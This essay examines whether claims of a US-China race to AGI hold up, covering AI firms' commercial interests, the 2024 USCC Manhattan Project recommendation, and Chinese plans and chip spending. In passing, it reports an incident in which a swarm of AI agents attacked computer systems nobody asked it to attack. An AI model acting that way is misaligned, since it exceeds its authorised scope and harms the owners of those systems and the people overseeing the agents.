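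AI companies that agree about beating China disagree about how to do it, and each favors an approach that is also good for its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened. Meta has funded advertisements about the AI race through a group that opposes a patchwork of state laws. This pattern is perhaps the most telling evidence that business interests shape the recommendations, which would probably not match each company's products so closely if they were based on facts about China.

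Some individuals have interests of their own. Jacob Helberg sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. He was also an adviser to Karp, whose company could expect work from such a project, and has since become an under secretary of state. Aschenbrenner had called for a trillion-dollar programme to build energy capacity, chips and data centres. His investment fund, which mainly buys shares in companies in those industries, now manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

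The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded some of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. Liu discloses this and has still criticised Amodei.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing for superintelligence, and concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A well-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force gave high estimates of a Soviet missile force that turned out to be tiny.

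A history of this kind can show who used an argument, when, and what they wanted at the time, but not what they would have said with nothing to gain. To test that, a researcher would also have to count the times company leaders spoke against their interests, and compare the leaders' statements with those of China experts who had no money at stake.

### Whether the interest matters

A speaker with a financial stake may still be right. How much the stake should count depends on the support the speaker offers. Anyone can look up the 2030 goal or the number of chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned, so it hardly matters who mentions them. When a speaker offers no evidence, readers have to rely on the speaker's judgement and honesty, and a financial stake is a good reason for doubt. Altman's predictions about authoritarian governments and OpenAI's remark about the CCP's determination are unsupported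 in this way.

Some advocates also held their views before they made money from them, and Liu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Tarun Chhabra, for example, helped to develop chip controls in the Biden White House before he joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) repeated for the company what he had already argued as an official, telling senators that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote a Wall Street Journal article with Amodei in January 2025 that urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage" in AI (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025).

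Altman's early statements are weaker evidence of sincerity, because he was already asking for money in 2017. Aschenbrenner put money into his own forecast, which suggests that he believed it. But the fund is betting that companies will keep building data centres, and that bet can pay off whatever Beijing intends, so the investment is evidence that he is sincere about AI but hardly evidence of his views about the CCP.

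Anthropic gave up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra said that no other frontier developer had done so. According to TBPN's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the company had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If so, keeping chips from China was protecting little of Anthropic's business at the time.

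That defence was weaker by the summer. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), ranked above most models from the leading American companies. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of illicitly copying its models' abilities by distillation. A strong model that customers can download directly threatens a company that sells access to its own, so Anthropic had more to gain from restrictions on Chinese developers in late 2026 than when Amodei first asked for them.

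### What the leaders said in 2026

Amodei's tone was even harsher at Davos in early 2026, where he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In a May paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid "squandering" it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* highlights the paper's estimate that Huawei would provide only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

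The newsletter ChinAI questions the paper's military claims. Its author studied how electricity changed armed forces and found that the process took decades and that the main effects came through communication, transport and logistics, rather than spectacular weapons like the drone swarms that worry Anthropic. He allows that AI might be different if it speeds up its own development. If AI spreads through armed forces as slowly as electricity did, a one-year Chinese lead would matter much less than Amodei fears, however bad Beijing's intentions are.

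The policy then changed in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while recognizing how hard it is to check that they comply.

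Parekh (2026) records in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before. Karpf (2026) grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leading company loses least when everyone slows down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead".

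Amodei's description of Beijing did not soften along with the policy. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his main passage on China, in which he says that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. He writes that projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they escape those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. He concludes that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he calls the argument an "incomplete link chain" because Amodei doesn't explain how a lead in models becomes military domination.

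Amodei's description of Chinese AI developers is more negative in two ways than it was in January 2025. He wrote then that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and that they seemed to be curious people who wanted to make useful technology. By September 2026 he was writing about "CCP-associated projects", a phrase that blurs the difference between private companies and the state. He also stated flatly that Chinese projects will run risks that American ones prevent. The DeepSeek essay did not make that claim, although he criticised DeepSeek's results on a safety test soon after writing it. Other parts of the 2026 essay undermine this contrast between Chinese and American projects. One of his two reasons for slowing down was a dangerous failure at OpenAI, and he says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

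Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He made much the same requests in 2025 as a way to win the race, but now he also wants a longer lead to give American companies time to work on safety. China's commerce ministry denounced the essay. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the same charge of commercial motives as the American critics, though a party newspaper has an obvious interest in making it.

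Amodei (2026) kept the same combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He wrote that "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as a reason not to pause. But he also wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. This is a change from 2024, when he expected to offer adversaries a bargain only after the democracies had gained a clear lead. He now thinks some cooperation with Beijing is worth attempting while the race is still close, which makes sense only if Beijing has some interest in safety or in keeping its word.

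Altman's manner has changed more than what he writes about Beijing's aims. In August, Axios described him as trying to take both sides in the American dispute over open models and slowing down. Shultz (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that in September Altman was reportedly due to attend a state dinner for Xi Jinping, shortly after Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

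Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's new policy still relies too little on Beijing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and the CCP seemed "determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and then as slowly as it could without losing. OpenAI asserted in March 2025 that the CCP had a similar determination, whereas Lifland wants Washington to find out whether it does by making an offer.

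## What the commission and committee reports say and cite

The reports written for Congress cite far more evidence than company leaders do, but most of it concerns Chinese industry and the Chinese armed forces, and hardly any concerns AGI. Official reports ought to be a better guide to Beijing than a company's submission to the White House, because commission and committee members usually have nothing to sell (Helberg, the Palantir adviser, was an exception), can call experts to testify, and may see secret intelligence.

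### How the commission works

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed the law making normal trade with China permanent. According to the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), its job is to investigate how trade with China affects American national security and to recommend action. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose the 12 commissioners, who rely heavily on a professional staff.

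The executive summary of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, and trips to Taiwan and Japan. American intelligence agencies also briefed the commissioners, who can put classified findings in an annex. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

That unanimity is weaker evidence of the commissioners' views on AGI than it might seem, because they were approving hundreds of pages, of which less than one is about AGI. But Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Robin Cleveland*, explains that the commissioners also voted on which ten of their 32 recommendations were particularly important, and the AGI programme is at the top of those ten. It also comes first in the full list, but only because that list follows the order of the chapters. The list of ten doesn't follow that order, so the programme's position there looks deliberate.

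### The recommendation for an AGI programme

In Chapter 3 of its report, on emerging technologies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asks Congress for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and names two specific steps.

The first is to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. Most federal agencies depend on yearly budgets, so a company would be reluctant to build a huge data centre for a customer that might lose its funding a year later.

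The second is for the secretary of defense to give items needed for AI a "DX rating". This is the higher of two priority ratings under a system that dates to the Korean War, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The Pentagon used the rating in 2007 to hurry mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq. It could put the government's AI project ahead of every commercial customer waiting for chips or electrical equipment.

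The programme would be less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The Army ran the original itself and in secret, but Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) quotes commissioner Michael Kuiken as saying that the new one "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". He added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

The recommendation sets no budget or deadline and doesn't discuss safety or how to control an AGI. It doesn't mention China either, so the reasons for a race have to come from the rest of the chapter.

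### What the chapter says Beijing wants

The chapter gives several motives for China's push into new technology:

- **Growth.** Xi is betting that high-tech industries can replace an old model based on infrastructure and cheaper exports.
- **Self-sufficiency.** China's leaders want to stop depending on "chokepoint" technologies, which foreigners control and could cut off. In 2018 a state newspaper listed 35 of them, including the lithography machines that print chips.
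- **Containment.** Beijing believes that the United States and its allies are trying to hold China back. In March 2023 the State Council gave this as a reason to become self-reliant faster.
- **War.** China wants to be better prepared for a possible conflict with the United States, over Taiwan or something else.
- **Leadership.** The party wants China to be a world leader in science and technology, and a superpower.

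The chapter also says China's long history of state technology programmes is often rooted in "fear of being dominated by technologically superior foreign powers". One early result was the atomic bomb, which China tested in 1964.

Most of these motives don't distinguish a country that wants to dominate others from one that fears being dominated, since either would want, for example, its own chip factories. American policy has also strengthened the defensive motives, and the chapter itself reports that export controls have spurred China's chip industry to develop faster.

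Preparing for war over Taiwan is the most threatening motive on the list. AI could help the Chinese armed forces, for example by finding American ships in satellite images, but this doesn't require AGI. The chapter's best evidence on military AI is a CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, most often for autonomous vehicles (38%) or for intelligence and surveillance (17%). The study also found that the American armed forces were buying AI for similar purposes. The contracts are evidence of China's conduct, but they show only that it wants modern armed forces, which is not in dispute. The commission also warns that the contracts predate the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT.

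### Where the claims about dominance come from

Chapter 3 has 626 endnotes, many of which cite Chinese speeches and policy documents. The table shows what the chapter cites for its strongest statements about China's ambitions and the power AI could bring.

| Statement in Chapter 3 | What the endnote cites |
|---|---|
| China is "seeking to dominate emerging technology industries" | Nothing |
| Xi favours technologies that he believes "can propel China into dominance this century" | Nothing |
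| Xi wants to seize the "high ground" of innovation | Five Chinese texts |
| China seeks economic leverage "through dominance in key technologies of the future" | One Western analyst and one Chinese ministry document |
| China hopes to "eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power" | Two essays by Western analysts |
| China is investing in AI partly to "leapfrog" the United States militarily | Research and testimony by analysts at CSET |
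| Leadership in AI could "reshape the global balance of power" | A report by the bank Goldman Sachs |

The claim about the "high ground" has the best support. Its sources include the 2016 national innovation strategy and a 2021 speech by Xi. Xi used warlike language in the speech, telling scientists to "resolutely win the battle over key core technologies", but he meant a battle against bottlenecks in China's own supply of technology.

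The sentence about eclipsing the United States makes the strongest claim about intention and most needs a Chinese source. Its endnote cites an essay by Arthur Kroeber on China's strategy for "technology-led growth", and "China Has Two Paths to Global Domination", which Jake Sullivan and Hal Brands published in May 2020. Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser eight months later. Brands has since joined the USCC and was among those who approved its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

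A reader who follows the note will find Western interpretations of what China is doing, not a Chinese leader expressing this hope. Citing either essay is still proper, and their writers know the subject well.

The two sentences without notes are unsupported, although the text after the second describes a real policy, "Made in China 2025". In 2015 the policy set targets for Chinese-made products' share of China's own market, including 80% for electric vehicles and batteries and 40% for mobile phone chips. China could meet all of these targets without dominating any other country, although success at home has helped its battery and car makers win customers abroad.

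In most of the chapter, dominance means leading an industry and using that position for growth and trade leverage, which falls far short of being able to overpower every other state. Such leverage can still be dangerous. Chinese batteries already support parts of the American electricity grid, and the chapter quotes experts who fear that someone could sabotage them remotely.

The executive summary goes further and refers to China's "goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power" without giving a source. It relies mainly on China's general conduct, including military exercises around Taiwan, violence against Philippine vessels and support for Russia's war in Ukraine. This conduct is good reason to expect aggression near China's borders and help for America's enemies, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing wants to take America's place. The summary also says that China wants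 "multipolarization", a world with several centres of power, which the commission interprets as a plan to weaken the United States and let authoritarian states act without restraint. That may be right, but China could want a world with several great powers without wanting to lead it.

### What the chapter found about Chinese AI

The commission itself concluded that China was having "mixed success" in AI. It judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and that each country had some advantages in data.

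The report's details are less alarming than its recommendation. One estimate put Chinese companies around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of the world's cloud market, while the three largest Chinese providers had about 8%. In February 2024, industry insiders told the New York Times that Chinese AI models were at least a year behind American ones. Two months later, Alibaba's chairman said the gap was at least two years. But by June some analysts thought the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4. The gap has narrowed a good deal since the report came out.

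By one estimate, state-led investment in China's chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and a further fund of $47.5 billion followed in May 2024. But the chapter doesn't seem to describe a single national project to build AGI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and the head of Baidu complained that there were too many of them and that they were wasting computing power. At least 16 local governments were giving companies coupons for cheap access to scarce chips in state-run data centres. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have given those chips to one or two teams.

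The chapter describes a more concentrated effort in quantum technology. According to Chinese media, one state laboratory in Hefei received $1.06 billion in 2017. Baidu and Alibaba later closed their own quantum laboratories, and an expert told the commission that China appeared to be "doubling down" on national laboratories. The commission found nothing comparable in AI. A secret AI project might not appear in public sources, but in that case a public report can't be evidence that it exists.

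### "China is racing towards AGI"

On the day the commission published its report, Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete, that nothing in the report supported this claim. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only "a handful of mentions" of AGI in the report, all in the parts that recommend building it.

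The text supports his claim. Chapter 3 devotes 26 pages to AI, from chips and cloud computing to weapons and disinformation, but never uses the term AGI. The term is also absent from the closing pages on implications for the United States. Even the recommendation to restrict Chinese humanoid robots has a supporting text box of about two pages, but the commission's most prominent recommendation has no supporting analysis. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) mentions AGI only in the first of its 32 recommendations.

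In the same list, the commission asked the intelligence agencies to study China's purchases of Iranian oil and to assess how well they could spot Chinese preparations for war. It also asked for a permanent archive of Chinese web pages, because documents that help foreign analysts understand Beijing's plans keep disappearing from the internet. It did not ask for an assessment of whether China was trying to build AGI, though one would have cost very little compared with a Manhattan Project.

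Helberg may have had evidence that he couldn't share, since the commissioners received classified briefings. It's also unclear whether he used "China" to mean the party leadership or some Chinese companies, whose ambitions could be quite different. Lovely asked him for comment and received no reply. Readers can't use the report to check his statement to Reuters, so without further evidence it is only an assertion.

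Lovely overstates his case in places. He found little about China's intentions for AI beyond a wish to withstand American containment, but the chapter also discusses military uses at some length. His figure of 793 pages for the report matches the one in *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-owned China Daily. But his count of 344 endnotes is wrong, because Chapter 3 alone has almost twice that many. Numbering restarts in each chapter, and the notes in the last one, the USCC's *Chapter 10 Hong Kong* (2024), run past 320, so Lovely probably mistook the number of the final note for the total. His mistake makes the commission look less thorough than it was. It also weakens his own argument, because the lack of any reference on this point is more surprising in a report with thousands of references.

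He also criticises the commission's grasp of AI. The report calls OpenAI a model, for example, when it is a company. Such errors hardly affect the evidence about China. A more serious problem is the commission's loose definition of AGI, which would make it hard to tell when the programme had succeeded, or whether China was racing towards the same thing.

Lovely later added a reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who passes on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, from meetings with investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little appetite for one. He described a quiet confidence that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then make most of the money from it. This account is second-hand and based on one man's conversations in 2024, before DeepSeek's success changed the mood in both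 countries. But it is evidence about Chinese attitudes to AGI, and the commission's report contains none.

### The argument for being first

Kuiken defended the recommendation by telling Axios that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and he argued that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". This defence doesn't depend on Helberg being right, because it hardly matters on this view whether Beijing has an AGI programme today. Kuiken has separately argued for assuming that China will spring a surprise.

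The commission gives a premise for this argument in the abstract of Chapter 3, where it writes that a country with a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour. AGI could well be such a technology, because an AI system that can do AI research might keep its owner ahead. But the commission never makes that case, and its evidence on other technologies is less favourable to the idea of a first-mover advantage. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but Chinese companies now dominate the industry. The chapter also cites work by Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, on China's difficulty in spreading new technology through its economy. Ding argues more broadly that spreading a technology matters more to national power than inventing it first.

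According to the chapter, the United States was already ahead, so it would probably have been first without a special programme. Giving AI priority over every other order in the economy makes sense mainly if someone might overtake the United States, and that depends partly on how hard China is trying. Kuiken's argument can therefore justify caution about losing the lead, but it can't show how much Washington should spend or risk to extend it.

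Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. In one scenario, it builds AGI a year before China could, and the news makes Xi declare an emergency and start the race that Americans had feared. Washington would then have about a year to sabotage the Chinese programme or strike a bargain before its advantage disappeared. Aschenbrenner proposes making an offer from a position of strength, but the commission recommends no plan for that year.

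### The other reports

The House Select Committee's April 2025 report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", calls the company the CCP's latest tool for "spying, stealing, and subverting" American export controls. The report says DeepSeek sends American users' data to China, censors its answers as Chinese law requires, probably copied American models by distillation and used large numbers of Nvidia chips covered by export restrictions.

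These are claims about conduct, and some are easy to check. Anyone can ask the chatbot about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores data in China. The claims about distillation and chips depend more on statements by American companies and analysts. The report doesn't establish that the party directed the company to do all this. A Chinese start-up would have commercial reasons to copy a rival's model and buy the best chips it could, and any company in China has to obey the censors. The committee's evidence shows that the party could make use of DeepSeek, which is a sound reason to keep it off government devices, but not that Beijing had a plan to reach AGI first.

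The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded in 2021 to continue the work of his AI commission, published its first major report, "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness", in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The report describes what might happen if China won the wider contest over technology: China would collect trillions of dollars in income, authoritarian governments would gain influence, and Beijing could cut off America's supply of microelectronics. Much of this is inferred from what China would be able to do if it won, which leaves open which of these powers it means to use. The answer may differ between AI and chips, where China has already restricted exports of some raw materials.

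The commission's later work still uses the language of dominance but has moved towards industry, with factories, satellites and minerals as its subjects. Its hearings for the 2025 report included one on China's ambitions to "dominate space", another on energy, and a third, titled "Dominance by Design", on a new wave of Chinese exports and the supply chains that Beijing could use against the United States. The report's main proposal for a technology race was a national "Quantum First" goal, to be reached by 2030.

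"Two Loops", the March 2026 working paper on open models, is more specific about AI. In the first loop, Chinese companies release their models freely, developers around the world adopt and improve them, and the improvements help Chinese companies stay near the frontier despite having fewer advanced chips. In the second, Chinese factories and robots use AI and produce data that improves the next systems. "Two Loops" describes Beijing's goal as industrial strength, not AGI. If that is right, the United States could build AGI first and still lose much of the contest Beijing is trying to win.

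## Is Beijing trying to reach AGI first and dominate through it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks and governance of advanced AI, thinks China isn't in the race that American advocates describe. He argues this in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. He and the researcher Kristy Loke also wrote in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

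According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers think today's AI is a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and may not want it. Their main concern is growth, which they hope to get by using AI throughout the economy. When Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. They agree that there is a race to AGI, but say it is between American companies.

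Amadori and colleagues quote a simpler version of the point: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the related talk of an AI cold war largely to officials and pundits who treat AI as a security matter.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, with the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, makes a weaker claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's, and one that is easier to defend. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington doesn't always act as if it is racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales.

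### The case against the critics

The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI as openly as their American rivals do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in an autumn 2025 talk, quoted at length in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). Much as American race advocates do, Wu treated AGI as a certainty and as only a starting point, to be followed by superintelligence that could keep improving itself.

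The state has AGI laboratories. Chan lists a new centre at a university in Hefei, a laboratory in Chongqing, and another in Beijing under Song-Chun Zhu, formerly a star researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in Wuhan, where researchers expose AI systems to real-world problems. The state also now owns part of DeepSeek, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference. Investors value the company partly because they expect long-term state support. In early 2025, when critics developed much of their case, DeepSeek's only funder was its parent company, a hedge fund.

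People close to the leadership have used the language of rivalry. Xi Jinping has called for China to seize the "high ground" of innovation. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". China's current five-year plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems, according to Janes, a defence intelligence company.

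Most of this evidence is about what Chinese companies and institutes want, which may not be what the party wants. Wu also gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI: wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create "the world's largest industry". Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

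In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, an imaginary debate on this issue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer notes that Xi and Premier Li Qiang both met Liang within weeks of DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei had the best seats at Xi's meeting, and that the government then promised AI-enabled phones and computers in its plans for the year but did not mention AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had also said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and may well be right.

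ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, mainly because it found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It also criticized the question for treating China as a single actor, when founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results and investors waver. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* makes a similar point, using the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian writes that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

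### What the Chinese documents contain

Race advocates most often cite the AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that its first paragraph already speaks of building a "first-mover advantage". By 2030 Chinese AI should reach world-leading levels, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The plan sets three stages, each with a target for the size of the AI industry itself and another for the related industries that AI is supposed to drive:

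| Year | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies world-leading | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion in 2017. It was both the 2020 target for related industries and the 2030 target for the core industry, so the two sets of targets are easy to confuse.

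The 2017 plan's targets for industrial output suggest that Beijing wanted a large and profitable AI industry. Such targets would be a strange way to measure progress towards a machine that could overpower other states. But hardly any government expected such a machine in 2017, so we can't infer from the plan what Beijing has wanted since ChatGPT was released.

Parts of the plan support the race advocates. The State Council wanted AI to "elevate national defense strength" and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also hoped that AI would let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and considered it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Andreessen was right that Beijing sees AI as a tool for controlling the population, but wrong to add "full stop", since the same paragraph of the plan also covers schools, medical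 care and pensions.

According to Chan, the 2017 plan mentions AGI once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models. Even that mention depends on the translation, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, used the term in April 2023. ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Chan both cite a later People's Daily article that explained it as the opposite of specialised AI, and they conclude that the leaders meant the more modest sense.

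The passage that Chan translates is more ambitious than that, equating general AI with "strong AI", which can reason from one case to another "in a human-like way" and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Many Americans would accept this as a description of AGI, but it contains nothing about AI that surpasses people, improves itself or gives one country power over the rest, the ideas that make AGI seem worth racing for.

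Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial revolution but, according to Chan, did not mention AGI. He invoked the "new whole-nation system", the party's phrase for concentrating the country's resources on a priority. A race advocate could fairly call that the language of mobilisation, but in the same remarks Xi also asked for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications.

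The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued that August, is almost entirely about applications. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the plan. Chan compares it to the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 and says that nobody "won" the internet.

AGI appears in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the country's legislature approved in March 2026. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, the government promises innovation in areas such as AI agents "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translators seem to have added "actively", because the Chinese sentence quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post, has no equivalent word.

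Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. That overlooks the passing mention in 2017, but it may well be the first in a five-year plan, and these plans guide officials throughout the country. Trivium takes the plan's use of "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't yet convinced that scaling up today's systems is the only route to more general AI. It adds that Beijing may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She infers that Beijing considers it a longer-term goal.

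Costigan also writes that the phrase about exploring is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI. But in a list of scientific projects, the government says it will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is firmer than "explore", and at least one of the state's AGI laboratories, the one in Beijing, favours brain-inspired methods. The promise comes at the end of an item on brain science, after treatments for brain diseases, and the separate item on AI doesn't repeat it. It looks like support for one line of research, though that is more than the critics usually acknowledge.

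The forum post concludes that the planners probably don't understand AGI, because they gave it less than half a sentence in 140 pages. But they may instead understand the idea and doubt it, or prefer not to advertise their interest.

The plan is ambitious about AI in general. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also notes its military metaphors ("storm heavily fortified positions") and its talk of "fierce international competition". He finds the American AI Action Plan strikingly similar, with its goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

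Some press coverage made the plan sound more like an AI crash programme than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the plan's text, that pledge covers chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other areas where China depends on foreigners. The next section discusses AI in more ordinary language. Better chips would help Chinese AI, but Beijing would want them even if it had no interest in AGI.

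### Whether the money and chips fit a crash programme

A crash programme to build AGI would need an enormous number of chips in a few places and a small number of teams to use them. In early 2025 the largest American clusters had about 100,000 processors, and the backers of Stargate, a data centre project for OpenAI, intended to spend $100 billion a year.

ChinaTalk compares this with what Beijing was paying for. The industry ministry had named AGI as a focus for funding, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but it had in mind data centres with just 1,024 processors each, about 1% of a large American cluster. An earlier national AI "megaproject" spread $300 million over dozens of small research projects.

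The Bank of China announced the biggest sum in January 2025, 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, including loans and insurance, and it covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft as well as chips and algorithms. Alibaba planned to invest about $17.5 billion a year in cloud and AI equipment, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024 and Microsoft $75.6 billion. These figures are from early 2025, and companies in both countries have since raised their spending.

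The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that China would build giant clusters if American export controls didn't keep it from getting the chips. Some evidence supports this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain. DeepSeek had to build its best-known models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls.

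A shortage explains why China has fewer AI chips, but not why it spreads them so thinly. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That is enough in number for ten clusters of 100,000, though many were weaker models that would be harder to combine. The chips went to many small data centres instead, and a lot of them stood idle. A government that believed AGI was close and decisive could have ordered some of them into one place. So how China distributes its chips is better evidence of Beijing's intentions than how many it has.

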